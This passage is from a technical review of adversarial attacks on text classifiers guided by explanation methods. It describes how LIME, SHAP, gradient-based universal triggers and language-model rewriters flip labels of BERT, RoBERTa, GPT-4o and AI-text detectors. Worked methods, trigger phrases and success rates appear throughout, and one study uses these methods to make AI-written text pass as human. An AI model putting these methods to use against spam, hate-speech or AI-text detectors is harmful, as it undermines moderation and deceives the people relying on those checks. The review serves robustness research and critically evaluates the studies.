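Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Explain2Attack*, tried to avoid occlusion's cost of one query per word by learning which words matter from a different dataset. Suppose the target is a classifier of IMDB film reviews and the attacker has a collection of labelled Yelp reviews of businesses. The attacker trains two networks together on the Yelp reviews. The first, the selector $\mathcal{E}$, picks $k$ words from each review, and the second has to predict the label from those words alone. The aim is to maximise the mutual information between the chosen words $X_S$ and the label $Y$, that is, how much the words reveal about the label:

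$$\max_{\mathcal{E}}\; I(X_S;Y),\qquad S\sim\mathcal{E}(X),\quad |S|=k .$$

The attacker then discards the second network and uses the selector to rank the words of a film review without querying the target model.

The rest of the attack does need the target's scores. It goes down the ranking and tries synonyms for each word. If a synonym changes the label and the sentence stays similar enough to the original, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that most lowers the score for the correct label and moves on to the next word. The attack only replaces words, but its ranking step would work just as well for deciding where to insert text.

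The targets were BERT and two older networks, all classifying reviews. On IMDB, the new attack cut BERT's accuracy from 92.2 to 11.3 percent with an average of 874 queries per review. TextFooler, a similar attack that ranks words by querying the target, cut it to 11.9 percent with 981 queries. On a set of much shorter film reviews, averaging 20 words, the new attack used about as many queries against BERT as TextFooler did (184 and 182, respectively).

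Skipping the ranking queries should save about 215 queries per review on IMDB, where the average review has 215 words, but Hossam and colleagues saved 107 on BERT and only 40 and 60 on the older networks. This is probably because the borrowed ranking was less accurate, so the attack had to change more words per review (22 instead of 18.7 on BERT, and 9.1 instead of 5.8 on the convolutional network). The reported figures may also overstate the method's performance, since they come from whichever substitute dataset gave the best result for each target.

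The paper reports no evaluation by human readers, and its examples show why one was needed. The attack changed "high fidelity" to "high faithful" and "this movie thinks" to "this cinematography concepts". A reader could probably still guess the sentiment of these reviews but would notice the odd wording.

### Having a language model write the text

*NaturalAdversaries* (Gabriel, Palangi and Choi, 2022) automated the step that Liang and colleagues did by hand. In the first stage, LIME or integrated gradients scores the words in texts that the classifier labels correctly, and the top 20 percent of words are kept. (XAI-Attack uses texts that the classifier gets wrong.) In the second stage, the small language model GPT-2 learns to write a text from its label and its influential words. At attack time, GPT-2 receives the words with the opposite label. If the words come from a hateful post, it has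 to write a harmless post around them, and a classifier that relies on those words may still label the new post hateful.

The result is a new text, not an edited one, so there is no earlier score to compare it with and no original label to preserve. People have to read each text to determine its true label. Gabriel and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 150 texts per method. The researchers attacked two classifiers. One, based on RoBERTa, detects hate speech. The other, based on a later relative of BERT called DeBERTa, decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

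Annotators rated 67 to 89 percent of the generated texts as natural, compared with 53 to 57 percent of TextFooler's. But the generated texts fooled the classifiers only 21 to 31 percent of the time, compared with 57 to 69 percent for TextFooler's.

It is doubtful that even these successes are due to the explanation. The hate-speech texts built with LIME fooled the attacked classifier 30 percent of the time, but they fooled a BERT classifier trained on other data 55 percent of the time. If the texts exploited weaknesses that LIME had found in the first classifier, they should work best on that classifier. A simpler account is that both classifiers make many mistakes on this kind of text, since GPT-2 had learned from posts that people wrote specifically to be hard for such models. Giving the generator random words would have tested this, but the paper does not include that comparison.

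The true labels are also open to dispute, because a text counted as toxic if any one of the three annotators thought so. One published example expresses approval of a vaccine's popularity and then raises the question of whether it would be good for democracy. This text was labeled toxic, so a classifier that called it harmless was considered fooled.

### Adding and replacing class keywords

In 2025, *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* used a much stronger model, GPT-4o, to write test sets of altered customer queries. The keywords came from a variant of LIME designed to separate similar classes. This variant prompts Llama 3 with the query and all the possible labels. It then works like LIME on 100 copies of the query, except that it fits the regression to $-1/\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. This transformation spreads out the tiny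 probabilities that long label names receive. Listing all the labels should make Llama 3 respond more to the words that distinguish similar requests. For example, in a question about an existing alarm, "check" matters more than "alarm", which also appears in requests to set one.

GPT-4o receives a query, its class, a wrong class, and keywords and example sentences from the wrong class. For keyword addition, GPT-4o is prompted to add one or two of the keywords while keeping the text natural and the original class correct. This is Liang and colleagues' insertion method, except that the language model writes the text around the keywords. For keyword replacement, GPT-4o replaces the words typical of the original class with words typical of the wrong one.

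Besides a fully trained RoBERTa, *Hybrid Attribution Priors* tests versions trained on only five examples per class. Their accuracy fell from 74.0 to 53.8 percent on Banking77, from 75.6 to 62.4 percent on HWU64, which covers everyday requests to an assistant, and from 88.0 to 71.7 percent on Clinc150, which has 150 kinds of request. The queries were not adjusted to make RoBERTa fail, so these drops are better evidence of transfer than a success rate from a search on the target model would be.

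The replacement half of the test set has a serious flaw, because its prompt tells GPT-4o to "ensure the modified text is classified into the new target class". Replacing "check" in "check my alarm for seven" with "set" produces a real request to set an alarm. If the example keeps its original label, a model that classifies the new request correctly is marked wrong. The paper describes no human check of the labels.

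### Reasons stated in words

The explanation can be a written reason instead of a list of numbers. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called Dynamic Deceptor, in which a language model writes out why the classifier probably gave a text its label. A second model turns this reason into editing instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth rates how similar the result is to the original. If the label hasn't changed or the similarity is too low, the cycle repeats with that feedback, for up to eight rounds. The simpler Static Deceptor leaves out the first two models, and the only feedback to the rewriting model is whether its last attempt worked. Comparing the two attacks gives a rough measure of how much the stated reasons contribute.

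The table shows success rates in percent when GPT-4o or Llama 3 served as both attacker and classifier.

| Texts | GPT-4o, with reasons | GPT-4o, without | Llama 3, with reasons | Llama 3, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 51.5 | 25.3 | 63.5 | 74.0 |
| Other spam | 47.4 | 44.1 | 61.3 | 75.4 |
| Hate speech | 96.8 | 92.0 | 98.9 | 89.7 |
| Toxic comments | 75.0 | 75.0 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
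| False news statements | 65.5 | 63.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

On GPT-4o, the reasons made a large difference only for text-message spam, and they raised the cost per text from 1.5 to 7 cents. On Llama 3, the reasons seem to hurt the attack on spam, but Sultana and colleagues found that many of the rewrites made without reasons were just short fragments of the original message, which Llama 3 had still rated as highly similar. A spam message that has lost most of its content may no longer be spam, so some of those successes are probably not valid. The procedure checks whether the rewrite works, but not whether the stated reason is the real cause of the label.

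### Explained words against random words

In *Explainability-Based Token Replacement on LLM-Generated Text*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and colleagues (2025) tried to make AI-written news, reviews and tweets pass as human by replacing some words with words from human writing that had similar word vectors. They chose which words to replace using LIME, SHAP or random selection, a control that most of these designs lack. Label validity is less of a problem here, since swapping a few words doesn't change who wrote the text. The table gives the percentage of 120 AI-written texts that each detector relabelled as human.

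| Detector | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees on word frequencies) | 65.0 | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| BERT | 25.8 | 5.8 | 16.7 |
| DistilBERT | 26.7 | 7.5 | 18.3 |
| Ensemble of six transformers | 27.5 | 6.7 | 16.7 |

LIME was five times as effective as random selection against XGBoost, which uses only word frequencies. Against BERT, LIME succeeded on 31 texts and random selection on 20, a modest gap for a sample of this size. SHAP did worse than random selection on all three transformer-based detectors, but the comparison is unfair because the SHAP edits changed less of the text. They scored 0.93 on BLEU, a measure of overlap on which an unchanged text scores 1, while the LIME and random edits both scored 0.84. Mohammadi and colleagues also ranked words by the size of their attribution regardless of sign, so some of the replaced words may have been helping the text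 pass as human.

The choice of replacement mattered as much as the choice of which word to replace. When GPT-4o-mini supplied "more human-like" replacements for the words LIME had picked, the share of texts whose label changed fell from 65.0 to 31.7 percent for XGBoost and from 25.8 to 9.2 percent for BERT.

*PivotAttack*, from 2026, has a similar control. It searches for a pivot set, a small group of words $S$ that holds the label in place when the other words are masked at random. The quantity it estimates is

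$$p_S=P\big(f(z)=f(x)\mid z\text{ keeps every word in }S\big),$$

where $f$ is the predicted label and $z$ a masked copy of the text $x$. The search adds one word at a time until $p_S$ is high enough. In the review fragment "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" was not enough alone, but "great" and "character" together were. The attack then replaces the pivot words with synonyms.

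In tests on an older recurrent network, using only the predicted labels and at most 100 queries per text, *PivotAttack* changed the label of 16.8 percent of Yelp reviews and 50.6 percent of short film reviews. With a random set of words instead of the pivot set, the figures were 13.7 and 46.0 percent, so most of the successes did not depend on knowing which words mattered. Finding groups of words did work somewhat better than scoring words one by one. Against BERT, *PivotAttack* succeeded on 47.5 percent of the film reviews, compared with 40.1 percent for LimeAttack, which ranks words with LIME. People who compared the two methods' choices noticed that LimeAttack often picked function words such as "of".

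### Fluency, label validity and queries

The next table compares the designs on the three points that matter most for using or testing them. The entries from before 2025 are of historical interest, since they mostly concern classifiers that newer models have replaced.

| Design | Evidence of fluency | Check on the true label | Queries to the attacked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues (2017) | Students spotted 2 percent of changes | The same students | One per word for occlusion, plus trials of each edit |
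| Hossam and colleagues (2020) | None | None | 109 to 874 per text |
| Gabriel and colleagues (2022) | 67 to 89 percent rated natural | Three annotators per text | With LIME, 2,000 per source text |
| *Hybrid Attribution Priors* (2025) | The prompt asks for fluent text | None reported | None |
| Sultana and colleagues (2025) | Inspection of some rewrites | A language model rates similarity | About ten per text at most |

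Query counts don't show when the attacker does the work. An attacker who builds a class list does so once, and can then alter any number of texts without querying the target. Searching on each text repeats the work every time, but the search can adapt to the classifier's responses. Sultana and colleagues need few queries because they rely mostly on language models, so the attacker pays to run those models instead of querying the target more.

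Fluent edits can still be invalid, as Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022) showed in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*. Their method, PLAT, masks each phrase of a text to find the influential ones, then has a language model propose up to 5,000 replacements for each. A filter removes candidates that fit another class better than the original one. For a candidate phrase $b$ and original label $y$, it computes

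$$R(b)=\frac{L(b\mid y)}{\max_{y'\neq y}L(b\mid y')},$$

where $L(b\mid y)$ is the likelihood of the phrase in its context according to a language model trained on texts with label $y$. Only candidates with a ratio of at least 1 remain.

Human readers judged 100 successful attacks on Yelp reviews from each of three methods. PLAT preserved the original sentiment in 77.1 percent of its attacks, CLARE in 49.8 percent and MAYA, another phrase-level attack, in 53.5 percent. All three had reported success rates of 97 to 98 percent, but counting only the attacks that preserved the sentiment lowers these to about 76 percent for PLAT, 48 percent for CLARE and 52 percent for MAYA. Readers still found CLARE's texts as fluent as PLAT's. In one complaint that the food had "really plummeted", for example, CLARE changed the verb to "soared", which reversed the meaning but left the sentence fluent.

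The filter that Lei and colleagues used conflicts with the basic idea of explanation-guided insertion, because phrases taken from explanations tend to contain words typical of the target class. "Captivating" is more likely in a positive review than in a negative one, so the filter would probably reject it as an insertion into the complaint about the dull thriller, even though "promised a captivating thriller" doesn't change the verdict. A looser filter would admit that phrase, but it would also admit "the film is captivating", which does change the verdict. To distinguish the two, a filter has to identify what the inserted word describes.

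## Can a classifier's mistakes supply the phrases?

Words that push a score towards the target label are often real evidence for that label, so inserting them can change a text's true label. An attacker can try to avoid this by taking words from texts the classifier got wrong. Suppose a model labels a hostile film review positive, and an explanation attributes the error to the word "like" in "looks like a school play". The word raises the positive score, but any reader would still call the review negative. Bayer, Neiczer and colleagues (2024) built an insertion attack on this idea in *XAI-Attack*. They mainly wanted examples for training more robust classifiers, but an attacker could also use the method because it needs only the model's predicted labels.

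They attacked DistilBERT, trained on tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language tests. In SST-2, the model labels a snippet of a film review as positive or negative. In QQP, it decides whether two questions are duplicates, and in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question. In RTE and MNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, and MNLI has a separate label for contradictions.

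### From errors to prefixes

The attacker needs labelled texts that the model was not trained on. Bayer and colleagues run the model on these texts and explain every error with LIME or SHAP. From each misclassified text they take the word that contributes most to the wrong label, which gives a list of candidate words $W$. They then put each candidate in front of texts that the model classified correctly, and keep the results whose predicted label changes:

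$$A=\{(w;x,\,y)\;:\;w\in W,\; f(x)=y,\; f(w;x)\neq y\}.$$

Here $f$ is the predicted label, $y$ is the original label and $w;x$ is the text $x$ with the word $w$ in front. The words may look out of place, because Bayer and colleagues do not require the change to go unnoticed.

DistilBERT misclassifies about 84 of SST-2's 872 validation texts, so taking one word from each error gives at most about 84 candidate words. Explaining those errors with LIME's default of 5,000 altered copies per text would take about 420,000 queries. Trying each candidate word on every correctly classified text would add at most about 66,000.

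When a classifier returns only labels, LIME fits its regression to zeros and ones, so it provides no information about a text unless deleting some words flips the label. Deletions are probably more likely to flip the label when the original prediction is wrong, because models tend to be less confident in their errors than in their correct predictions.

### Two filters for real evidence

A word from a misclassified text can still be real evidence for the wrong label. For example, the SST-2 text "Hard to say who might enjoy this" is negative, but "enjoy" usually signals praise. Bayer and colleagues therefore tried two optional filters, whose thresholds they set after preliminary experiments.

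The count filter discards a word if inserting it flips more than 30 percent of the texts in a class, on the assumption that a word with so much effect must change the meaning. The indicator filter also uses explanations of the model's correct predictions. It discards a word that accounts for correct predictions on more than 1 percent of the texts in a class, since the model is using that word successfully as a cue.

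The indicator filter lets real evidence through when it is not common enough. In SST-2's validation set, 1 percent of a class is only about four texts, but few words will be the main reason for more than four predictions. "Enjoy" passed the filter. "Bored", "silly", "charmless", "insightful" and "terrific" apparently passed too, because Bayer and colleagues had to set them aside by hand when they examined the most effective words.

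The count filter can make the opposite mistake. Bayer and colleagues' main example of a neutral word that the model had wrongly learned to associate with a class is "strain", which changed the prediction on 1,511 positive texts. Those texts must have come from a held-out tenth of the training data, because the validation set is too small. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 67,349 training texts, so a tenth is about 6,735. If half of those are positive, "strain" changed the prediction on about 45 percent of the positive texts, and the count filter would have discarded it.

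Both filters evaluate a word without using the text it will be added to. Bayer and colleagues note that "not only unfunny, but downright repellent" is still negative with "enjoy" in front of it. But they count "enjoy but it could have been worse" as a failure, because the added word turns a complaint into a recommendation.

### Did the labels survive?

Two annotators labelled 100 original texts and 100 texts altered using LIME and the indicator filter for each task. Bayer and colleagues also gave the altered texts to three other models. The table shows how often each matched the original label, in percent.

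| Task | Annotators, original texts | Annotators, altered texts | Second DistilBERT, altered | BERT, altered | RoBERTa, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.9 | 75.3 | 19.4 | 34.2 | 61.8 |
| QQP | 85.5 | 73.4 | 33.0 | 47.7 | 76.5 |
| QNLI | 89.9 | 78.4 | 38.6 | 60.9 | 69.6 |
| RTE | 91.5 | 96.0 | 61.4 | 68.8 | 42.9 |
| MNLI, matched | 79.8 | 78.3 | 26.7 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 76.3 | 83.3 | 27.1 | 36.7 | 60.6 |

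Bayer and colleagues describe the annotators' results on original and altered texts as very similar, and conclude that the insertions rarely changed the meaning. That fits the results on RTE and MNLI, but agreement fell by about 12 points on each of the other three tasks. With 100 texts in each group, one such drop might be partly chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for all three.

By a rough estimate, one insertion in six changed the correct label of an SST-2 text. This assumes that annotators pick the wrong label 12 percent of the time, whether or not a text has been altered. If a share $v$ of the altered texts kept their label, then $0.88v+0.12(1-v)=0.75$, and $v$ is about 0.83. The true share of changed labels may be higher, because DistilBERT had classified all these texts correctly before they were altered. Such texts are probably easier than average, so annotators might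 have matched more than 88 percent of their labels before the insertion. Having people label the same texts with and without the added word would settle this.

Bayer and colleagues contrast the annotators with the attacked classifier, which is wrong on 100 percent of the altered texts. The figure is 100 percent by definition, because $A$ contains only texts whose predicted label changed. It would be the same if inserting a word changed the label of only one text in a thousand.

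Bayer and colleagues chose not to report a success rate, arguing that a success rate alone does not show a method's quality. That objection is reasonable, but later in the paper they credit the focus on errors with "a much higher success rate" without giving figures.

### What the word counts explain

To find out where these words get their power, Bayer and colleagues counted them in the SST-2 training data.

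| Inserted word | Predictions changed | Negative training texts with the word | Positive training texts with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| strain | 1,511, positive to negative | 70 | 36 |
| slaps | 849, positive to negative | 52 | 23 |
| pedestrian | 778, positive to negative | 13 | 3 |
| earnest | 397, negative to positive | 42 | 96 |
| innocence | 346, negative to positive | 17 | 28 |
| provides | 260, negative to positive | 3 | 63 |

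Every word flips predictions towards the class in which it is more common, as expected if the model had learned a shortcut. But the size of the imbalance does not predict the size of the effect. "Provides" is 21 times as common in positive texts as in negative ones, and "strain" is only about twice as common in negative texts as in positive ones, yet "strain" changed almost six times as many predictions.

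With classes of equal size, a naive Bayes filter would give "strain" a weight of about −0.67 in the log-odds of the positive label, so adding the word would flip only positive texts with a score below 0.66. DistilBERT evidently responds to "strain" much more strongly than the word's counts alone would justify. This may be due to what it learned about the word, or about related words such as "strained", before it was trained on SST-2.

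Some of these words may not be neutral. In a film review, "pedestrian" usually means dull, and a plot that strains belief is a bad one. A model that treats such words as bad signs may usually be right, even if it relies on them too heavily.

The counts also overstate the amount of separate evidence. The model and dataset platform Hugging Face describes the underlying corpus as 11,855 sentences broken into 215,154 phrases. Most of the 67,349 training texts are therefore fragments, and a single sentence containing "strain" can appear many times at different lengths. If the held-out tenth was selected randomly from these fragments, many of the same sentences were also in the model's training data.

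Short fragments are also easy to flip, because one word placed in front of a three-word fragment makes up a quarter of the new text. The 1,511 flips are therefore weak evidence that "strain" would move the score of a full-length review.

The experiment has no control phrases either. In the setting called random insertion, only the position is random, and the words still come from the explanations. If half of the held-out texts are negative, "provides", the weakest of the six words in the table, flipped about 8 percent of the negative ones. That is not far above the 6.5 percent that nearly every word could flip in the replacement experiments of Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues. The two experiments used different models and edits, but the comparison shows why the insertion experiment should also have included random words of similar frequency.

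### Why the examples transfer

The second DistilBERT misclassified 81 percent of the altered SST-2 texts, and BERT misclassified 66 percent. The models must have something in common that makes them respond to the same words, because if the added words had exploited only quirks of the first model, the other two should have classified most of these texts correctly.

The obvious possible explanation is the training data, which all the models shared. Bayer and colleagues also conclude this, saying that the method finds biases in datasets that all transformer models adopt. But the result does not show that the words would work on a classifier trained on different reviews. An attacker with no access to the target or knowledge of its training data would need that kind of transfer.

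The accuracy figures also make transfer look somewhat stronger than it was. If one SST-2 label in six changed, even a perfect model would match only about 83 percent of the original labels. That figure, or the annotators' 75 percent, is the right comparison for RoBERTa's 62 percent. On QQP, RoBERTa matched more of the original labels than the annotators did. Bayer and colleagues do not report how the three models classified the same texts before the insertion.

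The RTE results show little sign of transfer between the two DistilBERTs. The second matched 61 percent of the labels, but an ordinarily trained DistilBERT gets only 59 percent of unaltered RTE texts right, and guessing would get about 50 percent. A model this weak makes so many errors that many of the words identified as causing them are probably noise.

### Training on the altered texts

Bayer and colleagues then added the altered texts, with their original labels, to DistilBERT's training data. A model trained on many positive texts that begin with "strain" should learn to rely on that word less. To find out whether this also protects against other attacks, they used a test set from *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), built by applying 14 kinds of attack to the GLUE tasks.

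Wang and colleagues dropped automatically generated attack texts that failed to fool other models or had too many words changed. Five people then labelled each remaining text, and it stayed in the set only if at least four chose the original label. This screening removed about nine in ten of the generated texts. It also makes the test labels more reliable than those of the XAI-Attack training examples, which were not screened this way.

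The public test sets are small. Hugging Face's *Adversarial GLUE* page lists their sizes, so the reported accuracies can be converted into numbers of texts. The table shows how many texts DistilBERT classified correctly after training on each kind of example. BAE and BERT-Attack are earlier attacks that use BERT to propose new words.

| Test set (number of texts) | No added examples | LIME, no filter | LIME, indicator filter | SHAP, no filter | BAE | BERT-Attack |
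|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (148) | 48 | 68 | 67 | 58 | 66 | 63 |
| QQP (78) | 43 | 61 | 57 | 44 | 58 | 48 |
| QNLI (148) | 88 | 97 | 93 | 75 | 84 | 94 |
| RTE (81) | 47 | 65 | 52 | 38 | 44 | 45 |
| MNLI, matched (121) | 44 | 70 | 71 | 45 | 59 | 60 |
| MNLI, mismatched (162) | 47 | 62 | 71 | 50 | 62 | 67 |
| Total (738) | 317 | 423 | 411 | 310 | 373 | 377 |

The largest gain, 23 percentage points on QQP, is 18 more question pairs out of 78. The small sample alone can't explain a gain that large, but the nine-text gain on QNLI could easily be chance. The paper does not report how much results vary between training runs. The overall improvement from 317 to 423 is more convincing than any single row, but the best model still misclassified more than half of the SST-2 texts.

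The count filter gave the weakest results of the LIME settings, and on RTE it lowered accuracy from 58 to 52 percent. The filter may do poorly because it discards the words the model relies on most, which are the most important ones for the model to unlearn. Inserting the words at random positions gave the best SST-2 result, 75 texts, but lowered the QNLI result to 83.

With SHAP, the total was slightly lower than with no added examples. Bayer and colleagues noticed that the words SHAP picked had little meaning relevant to the label. Such words help preserve a text's label, but if the model hardly relied on them, teaching it to ignore them would achieve little. The result also casts doubt on the suggestion that explanation methods are easily interchangeable.

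The test texts were also not entirely new to the models. Wang and colleagues made the automatic part of their test set by altering GLUE's development texts, and Bayer and colleagues trained every model on those same development texts. The model without added examples had this advantage too, but the XAI-Attack examples are further copies of the development texts, each with a word in front and the original label attached. A model trained on many copies of a text may recognise altered versions more easily, whichever word was added. BAE and BERT-Attack also produce altered copies and helped less, so repetition probably does not account for the whole gain, but Bayer and colleagues do not say how many examples each method contributed. Adding the same number of copies with random words in front would show how much of the gain came from the explanations.

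Models trained with the added examples did slightly worse on ordinary GLUE tests. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points on RTE, by 1.1 points on both QQP and QNLI, and from 90.4 to 90.3 percent on SST-2, a difference of one text. Bayer and colleagues attribute the losses to biases that the validation data shares with the training data. For example, "strain" occurs in three validation texts, all negative, so a model that has stopped relying on the word gains nothing. The six words in the earlier table occur in 13 validation texts in total, all with the label that the shortcut predicts. This is good evidence of a shared bias in SST-2, but Bayer and colleagues offer no similar analysis of the tasks where accuracy fell further.

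### Related attacks since 2024

The missing comparisons would not be hard to run. PEASEC, the research group behind the paper, provides the code and links to the altered texts for each setting in its *XAI-Attack* repository, though it describes the code as experimental. Later studies have tested related ideas without repeating the experiment. The closest in aim is *UNMASK*, which looks for suspected shortcuts and then checks whether the classifier uses them.

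Other studies use explanations to choose which words to replace. Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, used LIME for this, but their main test of transfer used 12 variants of a single text. Eleven fooled BERT, one fooled RoBERTa and none fooled DistilBERT.

Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, combined LIME with a search that keeps several partly edited versions of a text as candidates. Their attack changed the predicted label in 97 percent of cases. But people who read a sample of the results judged that only 7 percent had kept their original meaning, while 63 percent had changed it and 30 percent were nonsense. The sample came from one fact-checking dataset, and nearly all of it targeted a RoBERTa model trained to resist attacks, so it probably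 shows the method at its worst. XAI-Attack preserved meaning far better, no doubt partly because it adds one word in front of the original text and leaves the rest unchanged.

Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Language Deception*, separated the texts used to rank words from those used to test the attack. They computed SHAP values on 100 news stories and ranked each word by

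$$\Delta S(w)=S_A(w)-S_B(w),$$

where $S_A$ is its average importance for the current class and $S_B$ its importance for the target class. A word with a high value supports the current class and not the target, so it is a good one to replace. In a story about school funding, for instance, changing "state" to "commonwealth" made GPT-4o-mini classify world news as business news.

They also used such rankings to choose important words to replace with synonyms, aiming to make the classifier give any wrong label. This succeeded against BERT in 4 percent of cases and against GPT-4o-mini in 11 percent on the 100 stories used to produce the rankings. On 6,840 other stories, the rates were 2.3 and 7.7 percent. The drop may be partly chance because the first group was so small, but Polish Wikipedia articles showed the same pattern, with the rate falling from 5 to 1.7 percent for BERT and from 5 to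 0.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

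## Does direct search find better phrases than an explanation?

An attacker who can compute a classifier's gradients can skip the explanation and search for a phrase directly. In tests on a single model, phrases found this way beat simple lists of cue words by a wide margin on film reviews and contracts, but by little or nothing on sentence pairs. None of those lists came from LIME, SHAP or another attribution method, so the tests don't show whether direct search also beats phrases chosen using such methods.

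### How the search works

The idea comes from image classification, where researchers showed in 2017 that adding a single faint pattern to images could make a network mislabel most of them (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*). Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) adapted the idea to text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, using a search that swaps one word at a time.

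The search starts with a filler phrase such as "the the the" and puts it in front of every text in a batch $B$. It then works to minimise the universal-trigger objective given earlier, here the average loss for the target label $\hat y$ over the batch:

$$\bar L(t)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}-\log p(\hat y\mid t;x).$$

Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the trigger's $i$-th word and $g_i$ the gradient of $\bar L$ with respect to it. Replacing that word with one whose embedding is $e'$ changes the loss by roughly $(e'-e_i)^\top g_i$, so the replacement rule is

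$$\arg\min_{e'\in\mathcal V}\;(e'-e_i)^\top g_i ,$$

where $\mathcal V$ contains the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. A single gradient computation therefore ranks every possible replacement.

Suppose the target label is negative, each embedding has two numbers, and the embedding of "the" is (0.1, 0.2). Two positive reviews give gradients of (0.7, −0.1) and (0.3, −0.5), whose average is (0.5, −0.3).

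| Candidate | Embedding | Difference from "the" | Predicted change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | (0.2, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.1) | +0.02 |
| soggy | (−0.9, 0.4) | (−1.0, 0.2) | −0.56 |
| timeout | (−0.5, 1.2) | (−0.6, 1.0) | −0.60 |

The approximation ranks "timeout" first, but it is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a word is a large change. So the search runs the model on the top few candidates. If the loss falls from 2.10 to 1.95 with "timeout" and to 1.62 with "soggy", the search keeps "soggy" and moves to the next position. Beam search keeps several partly changed triggers at each step instead of only the best one. Wallace and colleagues found that testing more candidates greatly strengthened the attack on film reviews, but beam search made little or no difference for classification.

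Because $e_i^\top g_i$ is the same for every candidate, the ranking depends only on $e'^\top g_i$. This product is the signed gradient attribution described earlier, averaged over many texts and applied to words that the texts don't contain. The search therefore starts with much the same information as a gradient explanation, but it can find new words and test them on the model.

### Results on reviews and sentence pairs

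Wallace and colleagues found their triggers on development data and measured them on test data. For film reviews, they barred the search from using words in a sentiment lexicon, since a word like "amazing" would be real praise. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" cut a recurrent network's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 percent, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6 to 23.6 percent. Longer triggers lowered accuracy further. Accuracy on positive reviews was 46 percent with a one-word trigger and 13 percent with a ten-word trigger.

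They also attacked a model using ELMo, a system that builds word representations from characters and context. The single "word" "u^{b" lowered its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1 to 51.5 percent. A list of the model's strongest cue words would probably not include such a string, because reviewers don't use it.

The other task used the SNLI dataset and required a model to decide whether a premise entails a second sentence (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Wallace and colleagues used the averaged gradients of two models to search for one word to put in front of the hypothesis. Adding "nobody" cut the two models' accuracy on entailed pairs from about 89 percent to 0.03 and 0.15 percent. It also cut the accuracy of a third model, which used ELMo and had no part in the search, from 90.9 to 0.5 percent. All three models were trained on SNLI, so the result shows that the attack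 transfers to a different model design, but not that it transfers to models trained on other data.

Contradictory pairs were much harder to attack. The best words lowered accuracy on them by an average of 8 to 19 points. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models treat many shared words between the premise and hypothesis as a sign of entailment. A fixed trigger can't exploit this because it can't repeat the words of every premise.

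A trigger can also fit its source model too closely. In a question-answering test, one trigger built on another model made an ELMo model answer 31.4 percent of "when" questions with a preset date. Removing some of the trigger's words raised this to 42.8 percent. But Wallace and colleagues chose which words to remove by querying the ELMo model, so the higher figure needs to be tested on new questions.

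### Triggers that read like English

Readers and simple filters can easily spot "zoning tapping fiennes". Its words appear an average of 14 times in the training reviews, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews, according to Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*. Their search changes the input to a text generator instead of choosing words directly. The generator turns a list of random numbers $n$ into a phrase, and each step moves $n$ in the direction that raises the classifier's loss on the correct label:

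$$n_{k+1}=\Pi\big[n_k+\eta\,\nabla_n L\big].$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ pulls $n$ back if it moves too far from its starting point, because the generator's phrases become less natural farther away. Song and colleagues ran up to 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting points. They then chose the phrase that best combined low classifier accuracy with high fluency, which they measured with GPT-2.

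They compared the result with the earlier search on the same classifiers and with two controls that used no gradients. Each control selected the most damaging of 256 random phrases. One control used phrases made of unrelated words, and the other used text from the generator. The table shows percent accuracy on test data with five-word triggers.

| How the phrase was chosen | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Entailed pairs | Neutral pairs | Contradictory pairs |
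|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 89.0 | 82.6 | 89.8 | 86.5 | 79.8 |
| Word-by-word search | 10.7 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| Natural-phrase search | 25.9 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 40.1 |
| Best of 256 random word strings | 47.2 | 23.9 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 53.4 |
| Best of 256 generated phrases | 50.3 | 43.8 | 0.0 | 13.4 | 55.5 |

Gradients clearly helped on reviews and contradictory pairs but added nothing on entailed pairs. The comparison somewhat favours gradients, because the natural-phrase search could improve each candidate 1,000 times, while the controls tested candidates unchanged.

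The near-zero accuracy on entailed pairs may not reflect real mistakes. One of the natural triggers is "he was jailed". A premise that describes a man playing football entails "a man is outdoors" but not "he was jailed a man is outdoors", so a model that stops answering "entailment" is arguably right. Song and colleagues asked people whether the texts seemed natural, but not what their labels should be.

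By that measure, the natural search partly succeeded. People judged 44 percent of the texts with its triggers to be natural, compared with 23 percent for the word-by-word search and 83 percent for unaltered texts. The sentiment lexicon did not keep out all evaluative words. One trigger from the word-by-word search, "vividly riveting soar", reads as praise.

The natural triggers worked about as well on test data as on the development data used to generate them, with differences of at most 2.5 points. Triggers built on a recurrent network also lowered BERT's accuracy, by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. When Song and colleagues tried triggers from one set of film reviews on a network trained on another, IMDB, accuracy fell by 29 and 18 points, so the effect does not depend entirely on shared training data.

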